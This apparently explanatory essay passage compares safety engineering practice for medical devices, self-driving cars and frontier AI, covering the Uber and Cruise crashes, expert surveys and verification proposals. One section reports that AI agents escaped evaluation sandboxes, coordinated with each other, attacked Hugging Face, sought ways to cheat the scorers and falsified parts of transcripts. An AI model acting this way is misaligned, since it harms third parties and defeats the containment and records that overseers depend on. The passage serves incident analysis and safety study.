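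Lee and colleagues also compared publicly traded companies with private ones. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, or about 0.33 recalls per device compared with 0.03 for private companies. After adjustment for validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, a publicly traded company's device still had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products faster.

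Market pressure could explain this, but so could company size. Listed companies accounted for 99% of the recalled units, so they probably sell far more of each device, which gives doctors more chances to notice a fault. Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints. The researchers did not adjust for the number of units in use, so a private company with few recalls might make safer devices or might simply have fewer customers to find faults.

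### The death in Tempe

Recalls show that a product had a fault, but it usually takes an investigation to find out why its makers missed it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in less than 40 metres under the braking assumptions in the AMLAS example. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed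 the system to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the operator time to take over, but she was watching a video on her phone. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

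A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but hazard analysis and requirements validation should have made the car safer even with a poor one. People often cross roads away from crossings, so engineers could have listed this hazard without knowing anything about neural networks. The one-second delay relied on an alert operator, just as Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots reacting quickly. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's braking system, which could have served as an independent safeguard.

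The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and safety culture, and Arizona's oversight of testing. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before they test on public roads, but NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers now depends on those reports.

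### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then misclassified the event as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash is usually a good rule, because a stationary car can obstruct traffic or cause another collision. But the rule created a new hazard when a Cruise car pulled over with someone underneath it. Requirements validation is meant to catch such hazards, and Cruise's engineers needed to consider this one. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after certain collisions.

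Cruise also damaged the system for learning from accidents by leaving the dragging out of its first reports to regulators. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These penalties enforced an existing duty to report crashes but did not create a rule about what a driverless car should do after one. Much of what the public knows about the crash comes from a law firm and an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired.

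### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access or contact with each other. They got around these restrictions, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later examined the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and about 700 took part in the attack.

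Isolation failed because the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service that could itself reach the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown faults in that service. In step 1 of the traditional process, engineers would have had to describe the environment, including every service an agent could reach. In a hazard analysis, they could then have asked what would happen if such a service failed to contain the agents, without needing to predict the exact fault. OpenAI has since begun to apply something like aviation's single-fault rule, building its network so that one compromised part does not give access to the internet.

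According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents at the time, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods knowing what the agents had done.

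The evaluations also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the models its customers use. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards when they want to know what a model can do without them, but the test itself then becomes hazardous, as Uber's tests in Tempe were, and needs other protections in their place. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

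The test was part of the problem. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. The agents kept looking for ways to cheat, and some thought the automatic scorer applied a check that OpenAI's version did not include. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Test engineers could also remove tasks they know to be impossible, or include a few deliberately and monitor them closely.

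OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. One of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and agents also obtained internet access they were not supposed to have. In early July, agents caused an outage of the shared service. The security team treated the outage as a security incident, made repairs and let the tests resume, but the people in charge did not know about the earlier observations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who may restart a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

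Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced its involvement five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026)), so the victim reported the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI then paused some of its training and introduced stricter internal requirements, which do not bind other companies. Within days, Reuters (2026) reported that members of Congress had proposed one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits.

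### Who investigates

The NTSB is a permanent federal agency that investigates transport accidents independently of the regulators and companies involved. It can compel people to produce documents and give evidence. It can criticise a regulator, as it did after the death in Tempe, but cannot make the regulator follow its recommendations. The NTSB and NHTSA are now separately investigating how Waymo's cars behave near school buses (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026)).

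No comparable body examined the Hugging Face incident. Its main published investigations came from OpenAI and from the reviewers it invited.

| | NTSB investigation in Tempe | METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Period and questions | Chosen by the NTSB | Period set by OpenAI, seven questions agreed with it |
| Evidence | Could be demanded | Supplied by OpenAI, partly on request |
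| Company's safety management | Included | Excluded |
| Publication | Decided by the NTSB | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI without payment. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and let them return twice for more data. They say their report mentions anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed, and they praise the arrangement as a precedent. The report is serious and more independent than anything OpenAI could have written itself.

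But the agreed questions left out much of what an engineer would most want to know, including whether the safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The reviewers also could not run further tests on the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

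The records were also less reliable than a flight recorder's. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The three report that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and say they could not rule out deliberate deception. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure.

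In July, METR had proposed more thorough investigations by outsiders. The Decoder reports that these would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Common Dreams quotes two writers, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body modelled on the NTSB with power to demand documents and testimony. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

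An investigator with legal powers would still need technical experts, and few people outside the leading companies understand how these models are trained, so Arnold and Llerena would have the federal body work with organisations such as METR. The body would also need reports of near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. Such systems are meant to record events like the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

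## What engineers report, and how universities, companies and governments divide the work

AI specialists already support reporting near misses, along with many other measures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on this and 49 other proposals for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited in spring 2023, 51 replied. About half worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profits.

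The experts rated each proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the ratings averaged 1.39. A majority supported 49 of the 50 proposals. Almost all of them (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a powerful model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits.

### Agreement on a measure and agreement on a method

These results don't show that practice is starting to settle, because the proposals mostly leave open how a company should carry them out. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement, and their figures support this. The general proposal to restrict how people can use powerful models scored 1.8. Two more specific proposals, to release models in stages and to consider offering them only through an interface that the company controls, scored 1.3 and 1.2. A proposal to adopt an enterprise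 risk management framework, which named two existing frameworks as examples, scored 1.0, and a quarter of the experts answered "I don't know".

The results of METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose two companies use them to decide whether the model can do a 40-hour week's work without help. Both have tested for a dangerous capability, as nearly all the experts want, but if they score cheating differently, one concludes that the model is well below the threshold and the other that it is far above. An agreed method would have to specify how to score cheating.

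The survey also provides little evidence of what safety engineers think. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they recommend that later surveys include safety engineers and specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Company staff gave higher ratings on average than academics did (1.54 compared with 1.16), which is surprising if one expects companies to resist safety measures. But the statistical test treated each person's roughly 45 ratings as separate observations, so it probably overstates the certainty of this difference. People who answer a survey about AGI safety may also be more cautious than their employers. Company staff were less keen than other respondents on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 compared with 1.9), and less keen than academics on notifying a government before a release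 (0.5 compared with 1.5). The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant.

The proposal to treat a company's internal use of a model as seriously as its release was one of the less popular, and the experts gave it only 1.0. It now looks more important than it did in 2023. OpenAI's model for long-running tasks later failed in new ways during internal use, and the company now requires a safety review before such use begins.

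### What later surveys add

More recent surveys also find agreement on general measures. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts who judged a list of measures against four kinds of risk gave the widest support to reporting incidents and sharing security information. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Engineers cannot work out from these findings how many tests a pedestrian detector needs.

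*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes strong agreement among experts on what to research, but also a gap between the best available methods and what developers do. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Some investigated accidents fit this view. For example, ordinary hazard analysis could have led Uber to plan for pedestrians away from crossings. This suggests that missing science is not the only problem. However, showing that a system will have almost no accidents is harder than preventing a particular one, and existing methods cannot yet show this for most learned components.

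*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which asked 272 experts about risks and who should reduce them. It ran in three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own answers. The experts rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, they gave competition a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before.

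That percentage summarises opinions and is not a measured frequency. It depends on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The survey's clearest result for the division of work is that the experts held AI developers and public authorities most responsible for reducing the risks, but thought users and the general public were most exposed to them. So the people who decide how much testing to do are often not the people an accident would hurt.

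### Requirements that fall behind the product

Interviews show more of daily engineering work. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 about the systems that vehicles use to sense their surroundings. Each interview lasted about an hour. The paper reports 13 companies, but its participant list names 11, including Volvo, Polestar, Scania and Aptiv.

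Their main finding is that written requirements fall behind the product. They call the accumulated gap "requirements debt", because a team that skips updates now has to make them later. For example, a team may start with an accurate specification for detecting pedestrians, then retrain the network to also predict where each pedestrian will go. The new function needs its own requirements, such as how far ahead it should predict. If nobody writes them, testers have no agreed way to decide whether a wrong prediction counts as a failure. A new camera causes similar problems, because its resolution and range change the network's input, and engineers have to recalibrate how the system combines data from its sensors.

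Testing can also fall behind. If a team retrains its network every four weeks but needs six weeks to validate a version fully, it will produce 13 versions in a year and validate 8. It must then either release some versions without full validation or not release them at all.

Hazard and risk analyses also go out of date. One engineer said that as tools and methods change, "the risk analysis will give different scores", and the team then has to adapt its tests. Another said that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, now has test variants for individual countries, so a company may need several versions of its requirements at once.

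Sixteen interviews, mostly about the Swedish car industry, cannot show how common these problems are, and Saeeda and Abraham were likely to hear about them because they asked specifically about changing requirements. Still, the interviewees described in some detail how the gaps arise. In the V-model, engineers write the requirements before they build the product, but some of these teams seem to change the product first and update the requirements later, if at all. This happens partly because companies retrain their own models and change their hardware quickly, and it has little to do with the race between frontier AI companies.

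Regulators have to decide how many such changes to allow without a new approval. For *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023) interviewed leading experts from regulators and industry in several parts of the world about vehicles that keep learning in service. The experts strongly supported requiring developers to write a safety case and operators to keep a safety management plan for as long as the vehicles are in use. They also supported allowing changes in service within limits the regulator has approved in advance, but disagreed about whether a person should oversee those changes.

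For instance, a regulator could let a car learn when to brake as long as it stays at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. That limit is easy to state, and a runtime monitor could enforce it. A limit on how the car recognises pedestrians would be much harder to write, because nobody can list every situation in which recognition matters. The experts thought such limits would be difficult to write. They also questioned whether regulators could develop and keep the necessary knowledge and staff.

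A panel of five people from General Motors, Aptiv, a start-up, a safety consultancy and the University of Michigan came to similar conclusions at the SAE World Congress in 2026. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who took part, summarises the discussion. It shows what a few experienced people agreed on and is not a survey of the industry. The panel wanted to keep hazard analysis, traceable requirements and several layers of protection, and to extend them to cover training data and performance that changes over time. It also thought engineers still need more practical methods for evaluating systems that learn.

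The panellists agreed that an automated car should sometimes break a traffic rule for safety, and that its developer should explain clearly which considerations come first. Engineers who accept these principles still face difficult decisions about the order of priorities, and they can get that order wrong. One of the panel's examples is a car that briefly exceeds a low speed limit in a parking area to avoid becoming an obstruction, but a rule about not obstructing others also led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

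### Machine learning researchers and safety engineers

The National Academies committee considers the divide between machine learning researchers and safety engineers its most important finding. Machine learning researchers tend to look for methods that work in many environments, and often define those environments only through the data they use. Safety engineers begin by describing one environment in detail, because the hazards depend on it.

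According to the committee, machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. Safety engineers are sceptical of AI, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. A ban is reasonable while nobody knows how to assure a component, but it gives safety engineers fewer chances to learn how. Their scepticism also has a technical basis. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, says it is widely accepted that machine learning disrupts the methods of safety engineering. It is the report of a seminar organised by researchers from three universities and Intel.

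Researchers have known about the divide for years. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) used interviews to look for the most serious gaps between machine learning development and ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, and identified three changes that engineers would need in order to comply with it. Eight years later, the SAE panel still found that many organisations keep AI development, safety and operations in separate departments. Li and colleagues give an example of how this can cause a failure. A network trained on simulated high-definition images will fail if the vehicle's camera produces only 800 by 600 pixels, even if the AI developers and the hardware engineers have each done their own work well.

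In their literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020. From 13,464 results, they kept 217 papers relevant to certifying learned components in transport. Only 14 of these, or about 6%, proposed a way to certify such a system directly. The others addressed parts of the problem, such as robustness or explaining a network's decisions, and most papers dealt with only one part.

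Only about a fifth of the datasets in these papers came from driving or aviation. Researchers more often used general image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. A full high-definition camera image has more than 2,600 times as many pixels. Experiments on small images require little computation and are easy to compare, but a method that works on handwritten digits may fail on a city street or run too slowly.

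The review stops in 2020, and research has grown since, so the proportions may have changed. The gaps it identified have changed less. Tambon and colleagues found no released standard for certifying machine learning, and the main aviation standard for it was still a draft in October 2026.

### What companies, universities and governments can offer

Universities do most of the published research on certification, while companies build the most capable models. In the review by Tambon and colleagues, about 60% of the papers came from universities alone, 32% from universities working with companies, and the remaining 8% or so from companies alone. OpenAI built all four of the general-purpose models that led Epoch AI's index at the standard-setting milestones between May 2023 and October 2026. These two sets of figures cover different kinds of AI, so they cannot be combined into one measure of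 the gap, but they suggest that the people who study certification seldom have direct control of the systems that most need it.

Companies have the systems, the operating data and much of the expertise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices because they employ many of the leading AI safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions. It also warns that market incentives will probably lead them to spend too little on safety. Developers would have less reason to look for better methods if a regulator prescribed every one, but they might do too little safety work if it left everything to them.

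University researchers are freer to work on theory with no immediate commercial use and to publish results a company would prefer to keep quiet. Much of the statistical work on how far testing can support a safety claim came from universities and from NASA. But academics often lack realistic data. Tambon and colleagues therefore recommend closer cooperation with companies, and think that adapting methods to one industrial partner at a time is more realistic in the short term than writing uniform standards. Their own project had Thales, Bell, CAE and Bombardier as partners. Such partnerships give researchers better data, but if the results stay with one company, other engineers cannot build on them.

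Governments have legal authority. An aviation regulator can refuse to approve an aircraft, and the NTSB can demand documents after an accident. Governments can also pay for research that brings separate fields together. The National Academies committee cites the American programmes on cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. Funding agencies began these programmes in the early 2000s, and the committee credits them with major effects on transport, medicine and manufacturing. The experts in the study by Ballingall and colleagues pointed out that governments often have too few staff who understand learned systems.

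Universities, companies and governments often fail to share information with each other. Participants in a 2023 workshop held by Schuett and colleagues said that a company might hesitate to disclose a risk it had found because someone could use the disclosure against it in a lawsuit, and that antitrust law could discourage competitors from working together. These concerns make it harder to carry out the measures with the widest support in the 2024 survey, reporting incidents and sharing security information. A company may favour both measures while its lawyers advise it to reveal as little as possible.

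### How three methods moved into practice

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has developed neural networks that find runways in camera images. It worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, on how to show that such networks are safe, and they published joint reports in 2020 and 2021. The reports set out a process called learning assurance, which extends the conventional V-model with steps for managing data, training the network and checking the trained model. Daedalean had a real system to examine, and EASA knew what kind of evidence a regulator would need.

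EASA followed this work with guidance for Level 1 machine learning, its term for systems that assist a person. The idea went from a company's project to a regulator's guidance within a few years. Progress from there to a consensus standard has been much slower, because SAE and EUROCAE's joint committee also needs the agreement of many other companies and authorities, and competitors that had no part in the work may have good reasons to object to it.

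The University of York has influenced safety engineering for much longer. The National Academies committee refers readers to T. Kelly's 1998 York doctoral thesis for an account of how safety cases work. York's researchers later extended safety cases to learned components with AMLAS. Borg and Henriksson, who had studied the gaps in the car industry's standard in 2018, then applied AMLAS to their simulated emergency brake.

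People outside York can therefore use the method, and other engineers can read the whole argument. To apply the same argument to road vehicles, a carmaker would have to supply its own data and decide for itself how much evidence is enough. It might also be unwilling to publish a safety case that reveals weaknesses in its product. A university cannot make companies use its method or show others how they used it.

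Safety cases for frontier AI have spread further in less time. Researchers published several papers on them in 2024. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* advised developers to write a safety case for their next generation of models and to commit to not deploying later generations until a safety case had passed internal review. It also advised them to share these with governments, for example through AI safety institutes. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had taken up the idea that year and worked with outside researchers on example arguments and templates.

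OpenAI introduced safety cases for training about two years later. The timing suggests that the academic and government work had some influence, but OpenAI could also have taken the idea directly from aviation and nuclear power, which it mentions as models. The company adopted internal review, as the 2024 paper had recommended.

The part of the work that depends on an outside authority has made less progress. EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft if the evidence for one of its components is too weak, so a company like Daedalean has a strong reason to find out early what the agency will accept. The AI Security Institute can advise developers and examine the models it is given access to, but it has no legal power to demand a safety case or to block a release if the case is unconvincing.

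## What settled practice would require: the main proposals

An institute that can only give advice can do little about a company that ignores it. Some proposals would therefore give outsiders more power to check AI companies. Others would develop better methods, gather evidence through limited releases, or slow AI progress until the methods exist. The proposals differ in which of the five marks of settled practice they would supply: agreed written methods, evidence that the methods work, independent assessment, learning from accidents, and trained people.

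### Extending safety engineering to learned components

The National Academies committee calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. Its research agenda lists ten gaps. For example, engineers need better tools for specifying and collecting data, practical ways to keep a network from relying on irrelevant cues, and verification methods that work on large networks. Filling these gaps would give engineers written methods and evidence that those methods work.

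One of the more concrete ideas concerns benchmarks. Each public data set for a safety-critical task would divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers would then try to keep a component's risk below a tolerable limit r for every plausible mix of scenarios:

Σ pᵢ hᵢ eᵢ ≤ r for every mix p in the chosen range,

where pᵢ is how often scenario i occurs, hᵢ is the harm an error there would do, and eᵢ is the component's error rate there.

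This rule can reverse a ranking based on average accuracy. Suppose detector A misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 100 in 10,000 at dusk, while detector B misses 5 in 10,000 at any time, and every miss is equally harmful. If 1% of encounters happen at dusk, A misses about 2 in 10,000 overall, fewer than B. But if dusk could account for up to 20% of encounters, A could miss about 21 in 10,000, and only B would meet a limit of 10 in 10,000.

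The committee also wants researchers to evaluate whole systems in the places where people will use them. A delivery robot is reliable if it works on the pavements it was designed for, robust if it still works in light snow, and resilient if it can cope with or recover from something nobody expected. Most research has measured the reliability of models on their own, and very little has dealt with resilience.

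A list of unsolved problems doesn't help an engineer who must release a product next year, but shared benchmarks have sped up research before. The committee credits ImageNet with spurring the methods that transformed computer vision, and says that few comparable public data sets exist for safety-critical uses. RobustBench is a less encouraging precedent. It gave researchers a clear shared test, but progress still slowed well below the estimated ceiling.

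### Showing safety before wide use

The committee also thinks regulators rely too much on investigating accidents, and it wants rules requiring manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used. American aviation regulators generally get involved early in development, whereas NHTSA, the regulator for road vehicles, more often gets involved near the end.

A self-driving car might take something like a driving test, in which it demonstrates skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. A technical committee would keep changing the scenarios so that companies could not design cars to pass particular ones. No test track can reproduce every condition, so engineers would also use a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the car and its surroundings. They would check the simulation against track tests, for instance to see whether the simulated radar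 shows the same ghost objects that reflections cause in real radar.

After releasing a system, companies would regularly report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would publish its analyses. The committee also wants processes that force companies to fix the causes in systems already in use. These measures would provide independent assessment and a way to learn from accidents.

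However, the proposed reporting duty covers only incidents in which a system misinterpreted its surroundings. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because two requirements conflicted, and a company might argue that it does not have to report such an event. Defining the duty by what happened, such as passing a stopped school bus, would be safer because the cause is often unknown when a company has to report.

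To supply trained people, the committee recommends more training for regulators, graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety, and joint conferences. It also suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on people. Before deployment, a company would submit its plan for assessing and controlling the risks, and the board would review the plan again as the work changed.

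A duty to show that a system is safe before release could amount to a ban where no method can show it. The draft of ED-324 already has this effect for the most critical aircraft functions, because it stops at level C. For less critical functions, the duty would be hard to meet but possible. It would not rule out every learned component, since Waymo already assembles a safety case before each release. The duty is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because regulators would first have to decide which uses the developer must show to be safe.

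### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They propose to add three things to it:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model

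For a self-driving car, the world model would be a set of scenarios with formal models of the car's other parts, the road, the weather, and the people and vehicles nearby. The specification would be a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, so that avoiding a collision could come before staying in lane. The verifier would have to show that the car follows the rulebook in these scenarios. On the road, runtime monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held. If the assumptions failed, a backup system would take over. It would have fewer rules to satisfy and make weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

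A proof based on a world model concerns how a network's answer affects people, while the robustness proofs for image classifiers concern only the answer itself.

The approach would supply a written method and a strong kind of evidence. It would also make independent assessment easier, because finding a proof can be very hard but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that once specifications and tools exist, verifying each new system should cost much less. If they are right, frequent retraining would matter less, since a new version would need a new proof rather than years of operation. Companies would also have less reason to skip a cheaper check.

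### How accurate the world model has to be

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two things a proof cannot establish: that the formal requirement captures what people want, and that the model accurately represents the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour by this formula, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁹/36,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is pessimistic because most errors in a model of traffic would not lead to a collision, but engineers would need evidence for that too, and the testing bound limits how much they can get from driving.

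Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. For example, it can allow for a set of possible movements by a pedestrian, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, since people might not be able to understand or check the model such a system uses. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them.

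Engineers can write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need AI for more complex surroundings. An early experiment shows why AI-written models would need careful checking. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of a reference model.

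A mismatch is not always a mistake, because two good models can describe a game at different levels of detail. But these games had known rules, and checking only whether the models ran would have accepted nearly all of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found the same weakness in specifications. When AI translates ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

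Perception is a further obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. It notes that a physicist could typically write down a method for steering a rocket, but not one for recognising their own mother. Detecting pedestrians is also a recognition task, so its method is similarly hard to write down.

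### Three of the eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby think Guaranteed Safe AI is better than the other frameworks they examined, but they object that it covers only three of the eight traditional steps: describing the environment, setting safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts of the process.

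The 737 MAX illustrates the objection. Suppose Boeing had proved that MCAS was safe in a world model where pilots always corrected the stabiliser quickly. The proof could have been valid, and the aircraft would still have crashed. If the world model had also allowed for slow or confused pilots, the proof would have failed and revealed the danger. But somebody would have had to think of including those pilots, and hazard analysis is meant to identify such cases.

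The two approaches are compatible, since engineers could do the missing steps first and use the results to write the world model and the specification. Proof would then strengthen verification, although Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to a verification failure. Proof could help more with learned components, because their verification is much weaker than that of aircraft software.

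### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It began in mid-2024, and its original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

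The programme has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped a planned strand of machine learning research. Dalrymple said that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive without its help. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from this strand to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

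ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, although the first round will finish as planned. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. More projects may follow, as teams could apply until 31 October 2026 for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each and were due to hear the result on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme ends in late 2027.

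There is good evidence that proof can work for security software. According to ARIA (2026), formally verified software withstood determined attacks in working vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, in an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Security software also suits proof because its environment is mostly other software, which engineers can describe much more exactly than a street.

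For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that the approach can make a car or a reactor safe. The programme's history also supports the view that the speed of AI progress matters. ARIA said it abandoned the projects that would have tested guarantees on physical systems, the ones engineers of safety-critical systems most needed, because AI was advancing so quickly. But faster progress has also made AI better at writing proofs, which may help develop the tools.

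The revised plan partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to check carefully. The programme includes building tools that show people hidden assumptions and unusual cases. These tools could help with hazard analysis and requirements validation, but engineers would still have to do both.

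### Learning through limited release

Another approach is to put a system into use on a small scale and learn from what happens. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its product under a regulator's supervision before wider release. The National Academies committee mentions that Singapore and the European Union have begun to use these sandboxes for AI. The sandboxes would supply evidence about methods and give regulators experience they often lack.

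In a staged release, a company starts with a few users or vehicles and adds more as its safety record grows. Some of the people put at risk never agreed to take part, such as Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in 2018. A review board can require consent from volunteers, but it is impossible to get consent from everyone who might cross the road.

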